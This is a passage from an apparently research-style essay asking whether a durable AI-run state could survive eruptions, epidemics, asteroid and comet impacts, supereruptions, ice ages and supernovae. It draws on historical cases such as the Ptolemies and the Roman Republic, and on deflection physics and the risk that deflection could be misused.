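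Manning, Ludlow and colleagues (2017), in *Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict*, began by checking the link between eruptions and floods against the yearly flood heights that observers in Egypt recorded from 622 to 1902 CE. The flood averaged 22 centimetres lower in years with large eruptions and 61 centimetres lower in years with the very strongest. Written descriptions from the Ptolemies' time are much patchier but also suggest poorer floods around eruptions.

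They then compared 16 eruptions with the starting dates of ten revolts against the dynasty. Three revolts began in an eruption year and five more within two years of one. Even if one counts two years on both sides of every eruption, those years cover less than a third of the period, so about three of the ten revolts would be expected to fall in them by chance. The sample is very small, but eight is well above three.

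Eruptions also coincided with the end of some wars abroad. Of the Ptolemies' nine wars with the Seleukid Empire, their great rival in the Near East, three ended in an eruption year and two more ended two years after one. The start of wars had no link to eruptions. When harvests failed, a king had less money to fight abroad and more need of his army in Egypt.

The third of these wars shows how this could happen. In 245 BCE Ptolemy III had reached Babylon when unrest at home forced him to turn back. The Roman historian Justin thought he would otherwise have taken the whole Seleukid realm. A papyrus from the period mentions an Egyptian revolt. In a decree of 238 BCE, priests recalled the years when the Nile flood failed and thanked the king for importing grain "at great expense". Large eruptions had occurred in 247 and 244 BCE, though only the earlier one could have caused the revolt that brought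 him home. The war was over by 241.

The dynasty survived that crisis and lasted another two centuries. In 207 BCE, two years after another eruption, a revolt began in the south, and the government lost control of parts of the country for 20 years. The timing of the eruptions is a good guide to when Egyptians rebelled, but none of the ten revolts ended the regime.

Manning and colleagues suggest that eruptions also contributed to the dynasty's long decline. They point to the 160s BCE, when three eruptions coincided with a sharp fall in its fortunes and only Roman intervention stopped the Seleukid king Antiochus IV from taking Egypt. This case is weaker because Antiochus first invaded around 170 BCE, and the first of the three eruptions came in 168. Elsewhere, Manning and colleagues call failed floods only a trigger, in a country where Egyptians already resented Greek rule, heavy taxes and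 the cost of the army.

### Okmok and the end of the Roman Republic

In early 43 BCE, the Okmok volcano in Alaska produced one of the largest eruptions of the past 2,500 years. Within 16 years the Roman Republic had given way to rule by an emperor, and Rome had taken Egypt from Cleopatra, the last of the Ptolemies.

McConnell, Sigl and colleagues (2020), in *Extreme climate after massive eruption of Alaska’s Okmok volcano in 43 BCE*, traced the eruption to Okmok by matching tiny shards of glass in Greenland ice to rock from the volcano. In one tree-ring record covering 2,500 years, 43 BCE was the second coldest year in the Northern Hemisphere and 42 BCE the eighth. No yearly climate record exists for the Mediterranean, so they simulated the weather there. In the simulation, some regions were as much as 7 °C colder than normal in some seasons, and summers in southern Europe were very wet.

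Ancient writers describe hunger in the same years. Mark Antony's army, retreating through northern Italy in 43, ate bark and wild animals. There was famine in Greece in 42 and in Rome for several years. According to Seneca, Egypt's Nile flood failed two years in a row. Cleopatra refused to help Cassius, one of Caesar's killers, because her country had famine and disease, and Octavian and Antony couldn't get grain from her either.

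Sextus Pompeius, a rival of Octavian, made use of the hunger. From late 43 to 36 BCE, his fleet blockaded Italy and cut off grain from Sicily and Africa. McConnell and colleagues think poor local harvests made the blockade much more effective. They also argue that the famine years left Egypt less able to defend itself, because revenue fell and farmland was abandoned, and made its grain more attractive to Rome.

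Much of this is plausible, but the order of events counts against the eruption as the main cause. Senators murdered Julius Caesar in March 44 BCE, about ten months before Okmok erupted, and the Republic had already had decades of civil war. Octavian won at Actium in 31 BCE, 12 years after the eruption. Neither the defeat of Egypt nor the start of the Empire would count as following the eruption under the ten-year limit that Gao and colleagues found in China. The end of the Republic would count if one dates it to 42 BCE, when Caesar's killers lost the battle of Philippi.

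The cold also struck both sides, and nobody has shown that it hurt the defenders of the Republic more than Antony and Octavian, whose troops also went hungry. The simulation doesn't reproduce Egypt's failed floods well, since its summer rain over the Blue Nile's headwaters stays the same or rises slightly. The case for the failed floods rests on written sources and on how the Nile behaved after other eruptions. McConnell and colleagues concede that direct causal links are hard to establish, and claim only that the eruption contributed to unrest and made political change easier.

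Their new date also matters for the Egyptian study, because Manning and colleagues had put the same eruption in 44 BCE. A one-year shift makes little difference to a ten-year window, but it could easily change a count of revolts that began in the same year as an eruption.

### Epidemics

Volcanic cold reaches governments through the harvest. An epidemic can kill the ruler and the army directly, while leaving fields and buildings intact.

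Smallpox weakened the Aztec government while it was at war with the Spanish. The disease reached Mexico in 1520 with a Spanish expedition. That summer the Aztecs drove Hernán Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and chose a new ruler, Cuitláhuac. He died in the epidemic after about 80 days on the throne, and many of the city's defenders died or fell sick while Cortés regrouped. Cortés returned with several hundred Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had fought for generations. The city fell in August 1521 after a siege of nearly three months. Smallpox had also killed the rulers of other towns, which let Cortés influence who succeeded them.

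Smallpox alone doesn't explain the conquest. It also killed the Spaniards' Tlaxcalan allies, although most Spaniards were probably immune after catching it in childhood. The Aztecs quickly chose another ruler, Cuauhtémoc, and their army kept fighting until the siege had starved the city. Smallpox might not have ended the regime if no enemy had been nearby to exploit it.

In the 1520s, probably before any Spanish army had entered the empire, the Inca ruler Huayna Capac and his chosen heir both died. Many historians blame an epidemic, perhaps smallpox. Two of his sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, then fought a civil war over the throne, so disease may have started the war by killing the ruler and his heir. Atahualpa had only just won in 1532 when Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured him.

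The eastern Roman Empire survived a similar crisis. A run of eruptions between 536 and 550 brought cold that lasted until about 570 or beyond, according to *Buried in water, burdened by nature*, and plague broke out during the cold. The emperor Justinian caught it in 542. The historian Procopius writes that army commanders in the east, hearing he might die, discussed whether they would accept a successor chosen in Constantinople without them. Justinian recovered, punished two of the commanders and ruled for another 23 years. Historians disagree sharply about how many people the plague killed, so it may have been a smaller shock than is often assumed. But Justinian's survival was partly luck, and nobody can know what the commanders would have done if he had died.

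### Five routes from disaster to regime change

In these cases, the cold, drought or disease rarely removed a government directly, but usually did so through people it needed or feared, such as farmers, soldiers, claimants to the throne and foreign enemies. A state whose soldiers and officials were loyal AI systems would need fewer people, though how far that would protect it is a separate question.

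**Lost food and revenue.** Premodern states took most of their income from harvests, so a bad harvest left them short of both food and money. *Historical dynamics of the Chinese dynasties* reviews several mathematical models that divide the population into farmers, bandits and rulers. In these models, some farmers turn to banditry when food runs short. This leaves fewer people to tax and increases theft, so the government can no longer pay its army and officials.

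Floods and droughts were one part of the decline of the Tang dynasty, which fell in 907, and they did their damage through the food supply. *Hydroclimatic instability accelerated the socio-political decline of the Tang Dynasty* models that supply between 800 and 907. Farmers had moved from millet to wheat and rice, which made harvests more vulnerable to drought. When floods and droughts ruined harvests in the north, grain stopped reaching the frontier army reliably, just as neighbours were raiding more often.

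Revenue can take years to recover. After the great revolt in southern Egypt, according to one papyrus, most of the farmers were dead and the land had dried out. Survivors had taken over some of the land, and officials didn't know their names because nobody was paying tax on it.

**Unpaid or disloyal forces.** Rulers can stay in power for a long time while their people go hungry if the army obeys them. In Ethiopia, Emperor Haile Selassie's government tried to conceal a famine in the north in 1973, and news of it badly damaged his standing. Early the next year soldiers mutinied over pay, food and water, and in September a committee of officers deposed him. In North Korea, a famine in the mid-1990s killed hundreds of thousands of people and perhaps many more. The regime gave the army priority for resources, the army stayed loyal, and Kim Jong Il stayed in power. Two hand-picked cases can't establish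 a rule, and Ethiopia's soldiers had grievances unrelated to the famine.

War adds to this danger because, as Gao and colleagues point out, heavy fighting gives generals more troops and more chances to rebel against a distracted court.

**Lost legitimacy.** Chinese rulers claimed a mandate from heaven, which they would lose if they abused their power or failed their people. Bad weather therefore counted as evidence against them. So could the effects of a volcanic eruption, which might ruin harvests, dim or discolour the sun, and make lunar eclipses unusually dark. Rebels, generals and neighbouring kings could then argue that the dynasty had forfeited its right to rule.

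The mandate also made it easier to accept the next dynasty, since winning power was a sign of heaven's approval. Warfare stayed high for about two years after a dynasty fell and then usually dropped. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fall of a dynasty may have been a way for Chinese society to adapt to stress. That may well have been good for China, but it's a bad precedent for a regime that wants to last, because the society recovered by getting rid of its rulers.

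Rulers knew the risk and tried to manage it. The Ptolemies' priests issued decrees praising the king. Manning and colleagues studied nine of these decrees and found that two date from eruption years and a third from the year after one. They read these three as attempts to shore up royal authority in a crisis. An omen could also help a challenger. In April 44 BCE, people saw a halo around the sun as Octavian arrived in Rome, and his supporters presented it as a sign of divine favour.

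A loss of legitimacy may have little effect on a government at first and then bring it down suddenly. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability in a Model for the Collapse*, modelled a state in which factions choose between accepting the existing order and rebelling at some loss to themselves. In their model, a little dissatisfaction is normally harmless, but once political inequality has built up, the same amount can set off a sudden collapse. The state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test the model against, so it suggests how a strong-looking regime could fail but gives no evidence of how often this happens.

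**Dead rulers and disputed successions.** This happened in Peru, and nearly happened in Constantinople. A disaster can cause a succession dispute by killing very few people, if the ruler or heir is among them. The Aztecs, by contrast, replaced Cuitláhuac quickly, so his death alone didn't divide them. The damage a ruler's death does seems to depend on whether the people with armies already agree on a successor.

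**Attack by less damaged rivals.** The Tang dynasty survived the eruption of 626, which may have helped it conquer its northern neighbours, the Eastern Turks, in 630. The same disaster can therefore end one regime and enlarge another. Attackers can suffer from the disaster too. The Khitan, who overthrew the Later Jin, lived further north and had presumably endured the same harsh winters.

Conquest may be the most common way for states to end. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation in which 30% of states collapsed from within and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest simulated empires all collapsed from within, because few neighbours were strong enough to invade them. A world government would be the extreme case, with no foreign rivals and threats only from its own people.

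### Shocks that toppled nobody

Studying only the regimes that fell makes disasters look more powerful than they were. Droughts, eruptions and epidemics are so common that historians can nearly always find one in the decade before a fall, and regimes that survived the same shock get less attention. A fairer method is to start with the disasters and trace what happened to every state they struck.

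China's Han dynasty outlasted the governments of Rome and Egypt after the Okmok eruption. Chinese records describe frosts in late spring and early autumn in 43 and 42 BCE, yet the dynasty kept power for another 50 years. *Cascading impacts of the Maunder Minimum on rainfall and society* describes locusts, crop failure, famine and disease in Joseon Korea during the cold decades of the late seventeenth century, along with violent struggles between factions at court. The Joseon dynasty lasted until 1910.

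Some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do it, according to the University of Exeter's announcement of the Scheffer study. This is encouraging for a civilization but may not be for a regime with fixed goals, because giving up those goals would itself be a change of regime, even if the same dynasty stayed in power.

It's unclear how far any of this applies to modern governments. Scheffer and colleagues left out states after 1800, partly because many of them still exist and partly because they think modern states work differently. Scheffer still expects unfairness and scarcity to cause discontent, especially when extreme weather makes them worse. The risk of falling may also change differently with age today. In Scheffer's premodern states the risk started low, but *Cliophysics*, an analysis of African political systems, finds that in many countries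 it is high at first, then low for a while, then high again as the government loses legitimacy.

Modern states can also import far more food than Ptolemy III did, but imports would help much less if harvests failed everywhere in the same year.

No government has faced a supereruption. The most recent one, at Taupō in New Zealand, was about 25,000 years ago, some 20,000 years before the first states. Tambora and Samalas, the largest eruptions in the Chinese study, each threw out roughly a tenth as much material as the smallest supereruption.

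## Which catastrophes could AI-run defences prevent?

AI-run defences could probably prevent most large asteroid impacts and, by controlling carbon dioxide, hold off ice ages. Nobody knows how to prevent a supereruption, and there are only ideas for dealing with comets and exploding stars.

MacAskill makes a much broader claim in his Forethought essay, writing that as technology advances, "almost any environmental risks could be predicted and managed". He argues that advanced AI could process far more information, model complex systems more precisely and forecast further ahead. But his examples of past upheavals are all common ones, and he doesn't discuss the rare disasters that matter most over a million years.

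A regime can prevent a disaster or survive it. Finnveden and colleagues rely mostly on survival. Prevention would protect the regime's subjects as well as its machines, but work on preventing some hazards has barely begun.

| Hazard | What people have done | What they have designed or proposed | What is only conceivable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids | Found most of those over 1 km; changed the orbit of one small one | Heavier impactors; nuclear explosions near the surface | Moving a 10 km asteroid at short notice |
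| Long-period comets | Spotted some a year or two before they passed | Better telescopes | Deflection with a year's warning |
| Supereruptions | Drilled into magma by accident | Cooling the magma, venting it, adding weight on top | Stopping an eruption under way |
| Ice ages | Raised carbon dioxide, probably delaying the next one | Deliberate carbon dioxide control; reflecting sunlight | A steady climate for a million years |
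| Nearby supernovae | Nothing | Nothing in detail | A shield of ice particles |

### Asteroids

Defending the Earth against an asteroid requires finding it early and then giving it a small push. Survey telescopes repeatedly photograph the same patches of sky, and software picks out points that move against the stars. Each new sighting narrows the range of possible orbits.

Astronomers have found most near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide but only about 40% of those over 140 metres, according to The Planetary Society's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory*. The Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey on 29 June 2026 that should raise the figure to 70%. If there are about 22,800 objects over 140 metres, as Nugent and colleagues estimated, some 6,800 would still be missing. NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope, will search for objects that are hard to see from the ground because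 they approach from the direction of the Sun. Engineers were inspecting its sunshade in July 2026, according to NASA JPL's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026), and NASA has committed to launching the telescope by June 2028.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first real test of the warning system. Astronomers discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to the Earth, and soon found that it might hit on 22 December 2032. The odds passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN's space office its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The odds peaked at 3.1%, the highest ever given for an asteroid of this size, and then fell to zero.

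Odds often rise and then collapse like this. The chance of impact is roughly the share of the asteroid's possible paths that cross the Earth. New sightings narrow the range of paths, so the Earth takes up a larger share of it, until another sighting shows that the asteroid will miss. 2024 YR4 also once had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope ruled that out in February 2026, when no other telescope could see the asteroid. Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals* reports that it will miss the Moon by 21,200 km.

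Asteroid impacts can be predicted only for a limited time ahead. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, estimated that the asteroid is about 61 metres wide and ruled out an impact for at least 100 years, which is far short of a million. Close passes by planets magnify small errors in an asteroid's estimated orbit. Sunlight also shifts the orbit slightly, because the asteroid's warm surface gives off heat unevenly. Better AI wouldn't remove these limits, so a regime would have to keep measuring the same asteroids for as long as it lasted.

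### How small a push is enough

The simplest way to deflect an asteroid is to ram it with a spacecraft. The impact slightly changes the asteroid's speed, and so the time it takes to complete an orbit. For an object moving at speed *v* on a nearly circular orbit, a small push along its path that changes its speed by Δ*v* changes its orbital period by a fraction 3Δ*v*/*v*. The factor is 3 because a forward push puts the object on a larger orbit, where it has further to travel and moves more slowly on average.

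NASA tried this on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. DART had a mass of 580 kg and hit at 6.1 km per second, according to TecnoAndroid's *Sonda Hera vola a rettangoli attorno agli asteroidi di DART*. The impact cut Dimorphos's orbital period of 11 hours 55 minutes by 33 minutes, or 4.6%. By the formula above, its orbital speed of about 17 cm per second changed by about 1.5%, or about 2.7 mm per second.

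The spacecraft's own momentum accounts for less than a third of that change in speed. Dividing DART's momentum, about 3.5 million kg m/s, by Dimorphos's estimated mass of 4.3 billion kg gives 0.8 mm per second. The rest came from rock that the impact threw backwards, which pushed the asteroid forwards as exhaust pushes a rocket.

How much rock an impact throws off depends on what the asteroid is made of. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft arrived in late 2026 and gave the first close view of what DART's impact had done. The side of Dimorphos that DART hit is now a flattened crater as wide as the asteroid, and Dimorphos is tumbling. Hundreds of boulders a few metres across orbit the pair of asteroids. The rest of the surface looks as it did before the impact, according to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). Hera has yet to measure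 Dimorphos's mass, which will show how large the push from the debris was. DART tested only one asteroid, a pile of rubble, so its results are weak evidence of how a solid or metallic asteroid would behave.

Now suppose astronomers find an asteroid ten years before it would hit the centre of the Earth. After a push of Δ*v*, it arrives 3Δ*v*/*v* of a period early or late on each orbit, and in that time it travels 3Δ*v* times the period. Over a total time *t* the shift adds up to

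*d* ≈ 3Δ*v* × *t*.

The asteroid has to shift by at least the Earth's radius, about 6,400 km, to miss. Ten years is about 316 million seconds, so Δ*v* must be about 6.7 mm per second, or 24 metres an hour. A real mission would aim for at least twice that, since the Earth's gravity pulls passing objects in and nobody can predict the push exactly.

An impact like DART's would change the speed of an asteroid the size of Dimorphos by 2.7 mm per second, so three would be just enough to deflect it with a decade's warning. An asteroid a kilometre wide with the same density has about 290 times the mass and would need about 700 impacts. With a century's warning it would need 70, and heavier spacecraft would reduce the number further. A 10 km asteroid would have a thousand times the mass of the 1 km one. For objects that large, or for short warnings, engineers have proposed setting off a nuclear explosion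 near the surface to vaporise rock, which would push the asteroid away as it escaped. Nobody has tested this in space.

An AI-run state could stop most asteroids without a scientific breakthrough if it had a complete survey, a stock of spacecraft and the patience to act decades ahead. This part of MacAskill's claim has the best evidence.

### Why comets are harder

Long-period comets take from 200 years to millions of years to go round the Sun, so astronomers have no record of most of them. A comet usually becomes bright enough to notice only when sunlight starts to vaporise its ice, a year or two before it reaches the inner solar system. Astronomers discovered Comet Siding Spring in January 2013, and 21 months later it passed Mars at about a third of the distance between the Earth and the Moon.

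With only a year's warning, the small shifts don't have time to build up over several orbits, so the push has to change the object's velocity by about 20 cm per second, 30 times more than in the ten-year example. Comets can also be many kilometres wide, and jets of escaping gas push them off their predicted paths. DART took more than four years to go from preliminary design to launch, so a regime would need spacecraft already built and waiting.

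Better telescopes would help astronomers detect comets earlier. Astronomers found a comet more than 100 km wide in images from 2014, when it was still about as far away as Neptune. It won't reach its closest point to the Sun until 2031. They would have less warning of smaller comets. Long-period comets probably cause only a small share of impacts, but surveys can't rule out such an impact over the next century the way they can for a known asteroid.

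### Supereruptions

The most detailed proposal for preventing a supereruption is to cool the magma. Wilcox and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described it in *Defending Human Civilization From Supervolcanic Eruptions* (2017), using Yellowstone as their example. Engineers would drill around the edge of the magma chamber, pump down water under high pressure and bring it back up at about 350 °C. Yellowstone already loses about 6 gigawatts of heat, and Wilcox and colleagues calculated that drawing out about a third more would stop the volcano from building towards an eruption. A power station could sell electricity made from the heat, and they put the cost at about $3.5 billion.

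Cooling the magma would be extremely slow. Solidifying 1,000 cubic kilometres of it, about as much as a small supereruption ejects, would release roughly 7 × 10²⁰ joules. Removing that heat at an extra 6 gigawatts would take about 3,600 years, even if no new heat rose from below. At a third of that rate, as Wilcox and colleagues proposed, it would take about 11,000 years. More boreholes would speed this up, but the slow movement of heat through rock would still limit the rate.

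A supereruption could happen before the work was finished. If supereruptions occur once every 17,000 years on average, there is a 19% chance of one somewhere in the world within 3,600 years. A regime would also have to cool every volcano capable of one, including any that geologists haven't identified.

The regime also couldn't safely wait for signs of an eruption before it started cooling the magma. Shamloo and Till (2019) studied crystals from Yellowstone's last supereruption, about 630,000 years ago, and concluded that the magma went from quiet to eruption within decades. If that is typical, the warning would be a hundred times too short for the cooling scheme.

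Drilling into the roof of a magma chamber could also set off the eruption. The roof could fracture and let gas escape, and a sudden drop in pressure makes magma foam, which drives explosive eruptions. Wilcox and colleagues therefore wanted to work from the sides. Engineers have drilled into magma by accident, in Hawaii in 2005 and at Krafla in Iceland in 2009, and neither volcano erupted. But those were small pockets of magma, so we can learn little from them about how a large pressurised chamber would respond.

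*Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions* (Denkenberger and Blair, 2018) lists more than 60 options. Some would strengthen the rock above the magma or pile weight on it, and others would vent the magma gradually or catch the ash. Most look far-fetched because of the scale involved. Iceland's 1783 Laki eruption poured out about 15 cubic kilometres of lava over eight months, and its gases and the famine that followed killed about a fifth of the country's people. Venting 1,000 cubic kilometres as lava would be equivalent to nearly 70 Laki eruptions. That might be tolerable if spread over 10,000 years, but nobody knows how to make a volcano release magma on a schedule.

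Cassidy and Mani (2022), in *Huge volcanic eruptions*, argued that governments had made almost no preparations. They noted that NASA spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on planetary defence, while no coordinated programme exists for large eruptions, and that only about 27% of eruptions since 1950 had had a seismometer nearby. They called for better monitoring, a dedicated satellite and research into altering eruptions or countering their effects on climate. An AI-run state could do the monitoring cheaply and learn which volcanoes to watch, but monitoring wouldn't give it a way to stop an eruption.

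A regime might forecast a supereruption decades ahead and still be able only to move people away and store food. Unless someone finds a much faster way to prevent supereruptions, a regime should expect to endure them.

### Ice ages and warming

Climate is easier, because people have already changed it without trying. In *Critical insolation–CO2 relation for diagnosing past and future glacial inception*, Ganopolski, Winkelmann and Schellnhuber (2016) modelled when ice sheets start to grow. In their model, this happens when summer sunlight in the far north falls below a threshold, which is higher when there is less carbon dioxide in the air. They estimated that the next ice age would probably not begin for about 50,000 years even without human emissions, but Barker and colleagues' analysis of past cycles points to a start within about 10,000 years.

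The two estimates matter less once emissions are included. Ganopolski and colleagues found that emitting a total of 1,000 to 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon would delay the next ice age by at least 100,000 years. People have emitted about 700 billion tonnes since 1850 and are adding about 11 billion a year. At that rate, they will reach 1,000 billion tonnes around the middle of this century.

A regime could therefore prevent ice ages by adding carbon dioxide to the air. Spread over 100,000 years, 1,000 billion tonnes is 10 million tonnes a year, about a thousandth of today's emissions. If it ran out of coal, it could heat limestone, which releases the gas. Adding too much would cause severe warming and rising seas, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air still work only on a tiny scale. But ice sheets grow over thousands of years, so the regime would have time to correct its mistakes.

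Reflecting sunlight acts much faster. Aircraft could spray sulphur dioxide into the upper air, where it forms droplets like those from a volcano. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. But the method only masks the warming from carbon dioxide. The droplets fall out within a couple of years, so if the flights stopped, most of the masked warming would arrive within a decade or two, which climate scientists call termination shock.

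Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, thought termination shock unlikely, because a state could keep spare aircraft and would have several months to restart before temperatures rose much. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, considered a worse case, in which another disaster causes a collapse that ends the flights, and the survivors then face rapid warming as well. A supereruption could be an especially harmful cause of such a collapse, because its sulphate would cool the world for several years and then clear, exposing the full warming before the state had rebuilt its fleet.

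It matters whether a defence keeps working when nobody maintains it. A century of disorder would do little harm to a defence based on extra carbon dioxide, because much of the gas stays in the air for thousands of years. A sulphate layer would be gone in two years if nobody replenished it, so relying on one for 100,000 years would give the regime a new way to fail.

### Exploding stars

*Long-Term Prospects* (Ćirković and Vukotić, 2016) proposes a shield in space as the defence against a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst. It rules out hiding underground. The gamma rays of a burst last less than 100 seconds, but fast-moving particles can follow for months or years and penetrate up to 3 km of rock. Shelters also can't save the ozone layer, whose loss is the main danger to life on the surface. Preventing the explosion would mean travelling to the star and removing matter from it, which is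 far beyond any foreseeable technology.

The proposed shield is a swarm of ice particles, held together by electromagnetic fields and guided by tiny machines. Ice weakens gamma rays exponentially with thickness, so letting through only a fraction *ε* requires a thickness of −ln(*ε*)/*μ*, where *μ* measures how strongly ice absorbs rays of a given energy. Stopping 90% takes about 13 cm of solid ice for lower-energy rays and 32 cm for rays ten times as energetic. A disc of that thickness and twice the width of the Earth contains as much ice as a ball 25 to 34 km in radius. The Kuiper Belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, has many objects that large.

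Getting enough ice is therefore easier than having the shield in place at the right time. Ćirković and Vukotić stress that the builders would have to know exactly when the star was going to explode, which is far beyond today's best simulations. The light from the explosion would give no warning, because the gamma rays arrive with it. The Earth also moves its own width in about seven minutes, so the shield would have to keep pace with it or be in place at exactly the right moment. Ćirković and Vukotić find no fundamental obstacle to building such a shield and think a somewhat more advanced civilization could emerge within several decades or a century, but they concede that people could do almost nothing today.

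The chance of a nearby supernova or a dangerous gamma-ray burst in a million years is only about 1.6%, so a regime could reasonably leave defences against them until last.

### Time to prepare

A regime doesn't need all its defences at the start, because it could use each secure period to secure one twice as long. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Starting with a ten-year period, a regime would need 17 periods to pass a million years. For a 90% chance of surviving them all, it would need about a 99.4% chance of surviving each one. Since each period is twice as long as the one before, the risk per year would have to halve each time.

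Forethought's example concerns leaders who entrench their own power, which they can keep working on. Natural hazards come at the same yearly rate until somebody builds a defence. At one supereruption per 17,000 years, the chance of at least one during a single period first exceeds 0.6% in the fifth period, which begins 150 years after the founding. For asteroids more than a kilometre wide, the chance first exceeds 0.6% in the tenth period, which begins after about 5,100 years. For exploding stars, this happens in the last period, which begins after about 655,000 years.

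The regime would have thousands of years to build an asteroid defence that people could probably build in decades. It would also have ample time to build a supernova shield. For supereruptions, it would have about 150 years either to develop a prevention method that might take thousands of years to work or to make sure it could survive one.

### Defences that nobody uses

An asteroid defence for objects over a kilometre across might go 600,000 years before its first real use, and even one for 140-metre objects would typically go more than 10,000 years.

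A machine that nobody turns on can break without anyone noticing. Reliability engineers estimate that if a part breaks at an average rate of *λ* per year, and inspectors test and repair it every *τ* years, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is about *λτ*/2, as long as that number is small. A part that fails once a century on average would be broken 0.5% of the time with yearly tests and about 5% of the time with tests every ten years. After 100,000 years without tests or repairs, it would certainly be broken.

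Skills disappear as well. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear warheads. It had stopped production around 1989, closed the plant and kept few records. When engineers finally made the material again, it didn't work properly. They eventually learned that it depended on an impurity in the old process that nobody had known was important.

AI systems would help with some of this. A stored copy of an experienced engineer wouldn't retire or forget, and it could inspect spare parts every day for 100,000 years. But no one had recorded the role of Fogbank's impurity because no one knew about it, and a copy of an engineer would have lacked that knowledge too. The best protection would be to use the defence regularly. A regime could deflect a harmless asteroid every few years, as NASA did once with DART, to test every step from telescope to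 impact. It couldn't rehearse stopping a supereruption in the same way, though it could practise on smaller volcanoes.

### The power to aim asteroids

Regular practice has a serious drawback. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994) that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. They argued that, given the human record of madness and error, building a deflection system too early could create a greater danger than the asteroids themselves. They favoured finding and studying asteroids, but wanted governments to build the means to deflect them only after finding one on a collision course.

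Simple geometry supports their worry. For every asteroid that hits the Earth, roughly 3,000 pass closer than the Moon. A kilometre-wide asteroid hits about every 600,000 years, but one passes within the Moon's distance about every 200. Turning such a near miss into a hit could take a push 60 times larger than the one in the ten-year example, or about 40 cm per second. With a century to work, it would take only 4 cm per second. An attacker, unlike a defender, can also choose the most convenient asteroid.

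Critics replied that an asteroid makes a poor weapon. It takes years or decades to arrive, astronomers everywhere can watch it coming, and other countries could push it away. Aiming it at a chosen city takes much greater precision than making it miss Earth. A state that wanted to kill millions could already do so with nuclear missiles in half an hour. These are good reasons to doubt that governments would choose asteroids for ordinary wars, but they apply less to someone who doesn't mind waiting or who wants to kill everyone.

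Rusty Schweickart, a former astronaut, also warned that if a deflection stops halfway, or doesn't push hard enough, the predicted point of impact moves across the Earth's surface without leaving it. It may end up in a country that was never in danger. Countries would have to agree in advance on who should bear that risk.

A single world regime would have no rival states to fight with asteroids. It also wouldn't have to negotiate over where a half-deflected asteroid might land, since it would decide which of its subjects to put at risk. But there would be no foreign government to notice a diverted asteroid and push it back. The critics' strongest reassurance depends on other powers having their own telescopes and rockets, and a dominant institution would have removed those powers. Finnveden and colleagues expect such an institution to stop everyone else from building weapons of mass destruction,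 so it would have to keep asteroid deflection, which can be used as one, for itself.

The power to redirect asteroids would belong to whoever directed the AI systems that ran the telescopes, built the spacecraft and chose the targets. In MacAskill's example, that would be an AGI charged with enforcing a constitution. In other versions, it might be one human ruler or a small group of them. An asteroid is also one of the few weapons that could destroy every copy of the regime's values stored on Earth at once, however widely they were spread.

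The chance of misuse would have to be tiny for the defence to be worth having. Defending against kilometre-wide asteroids removes a risk of about 1 in 600,000 a year. If the yearly chance of someone inside the regime sending such an asteroid at the Earth were higher than that, the regime would be safer with no defence. Even a misuse risk of 1 in a million a year would mean a 63% chance of at least one misuse over a million years.

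The regime could reduce the risk by dividing the work among three groups of AI systems, none of which could act alone. One could track asteroids, another could fly the spacecraft, and a third could check every change of orbit. The regime would have years to spot a diverted asteroid and correct its path, unlike with a missile. Dividing the work would help much less if all three groups were copies of the same system with the same flaw.

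Alternatively, the regime could follow Sagan and Ostro's advice and build deflection spacecraft only when its surveys found a threat. This would work well for asteroids detected a century before impact, provided the regime still knew how to build the spacecraft. A comet that appeared a year before impact would leave too little time to build them.

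## Could an AI-run state keep working through years of darkness and cold?

An AI-run state could probably keep working if it had already stored fuel and spare parts. Power would be easy to supply, since about 110 tonnes of reactor fuel would run a very large computing site for five years. Keeping the machines in repair would be harder, and so would feeding millions of people, if the regime depended on their work or existed for their sake.

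### How an impact darkens the sky

A large asteroid hits the ground at around 20 km per second and turns a huge mass of rock into powder and vapour. Some of this reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer of air that begins about 10 km up. Fine particles can stay there for years or decades, compared with only days or weeks lower down (Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues, 2025, *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*). Winds spread the particles round the world, where they block sunlight. Scientists call the resulting years of darkness and cold an impact winter.

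The best-studied example followed the Chicxulub impact in Mexico 66 million years ago, which killed about three quarters of all species. In *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust* (2023), Senel, Kaskes and colleagues measured rock dust that had settled in what is now North Dakota. The grains were 0.8 to 8 thousandths of a millimetre across, much finer than earlier climate models had assumed, and finer grains fall more slowly. In their simulation, the dust stayed in the air for 15 years and helped cool the Earth's surface by as much as 15 °C, and photosynthesis stopped for almost two years.

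*Fine silicate dust from Chicxulub crater excavation shuts down photosynthesis*, a conference summary by Claeys, Senel and colleagues (2024), describes a simulated plume of 2 trillion tonnes of dust, or about 4 kg above every square metre of the planet if spread evenly. In the simulation, photosynthesis first returned to its old level about 1.7 years after the impact, in the southern summer. Senel says in Discover Magazine's *Did a dust plume kill the dinosaurs* that sulphur and soot caused shutdowns of less than six months, compared with almost 620 days for dust.

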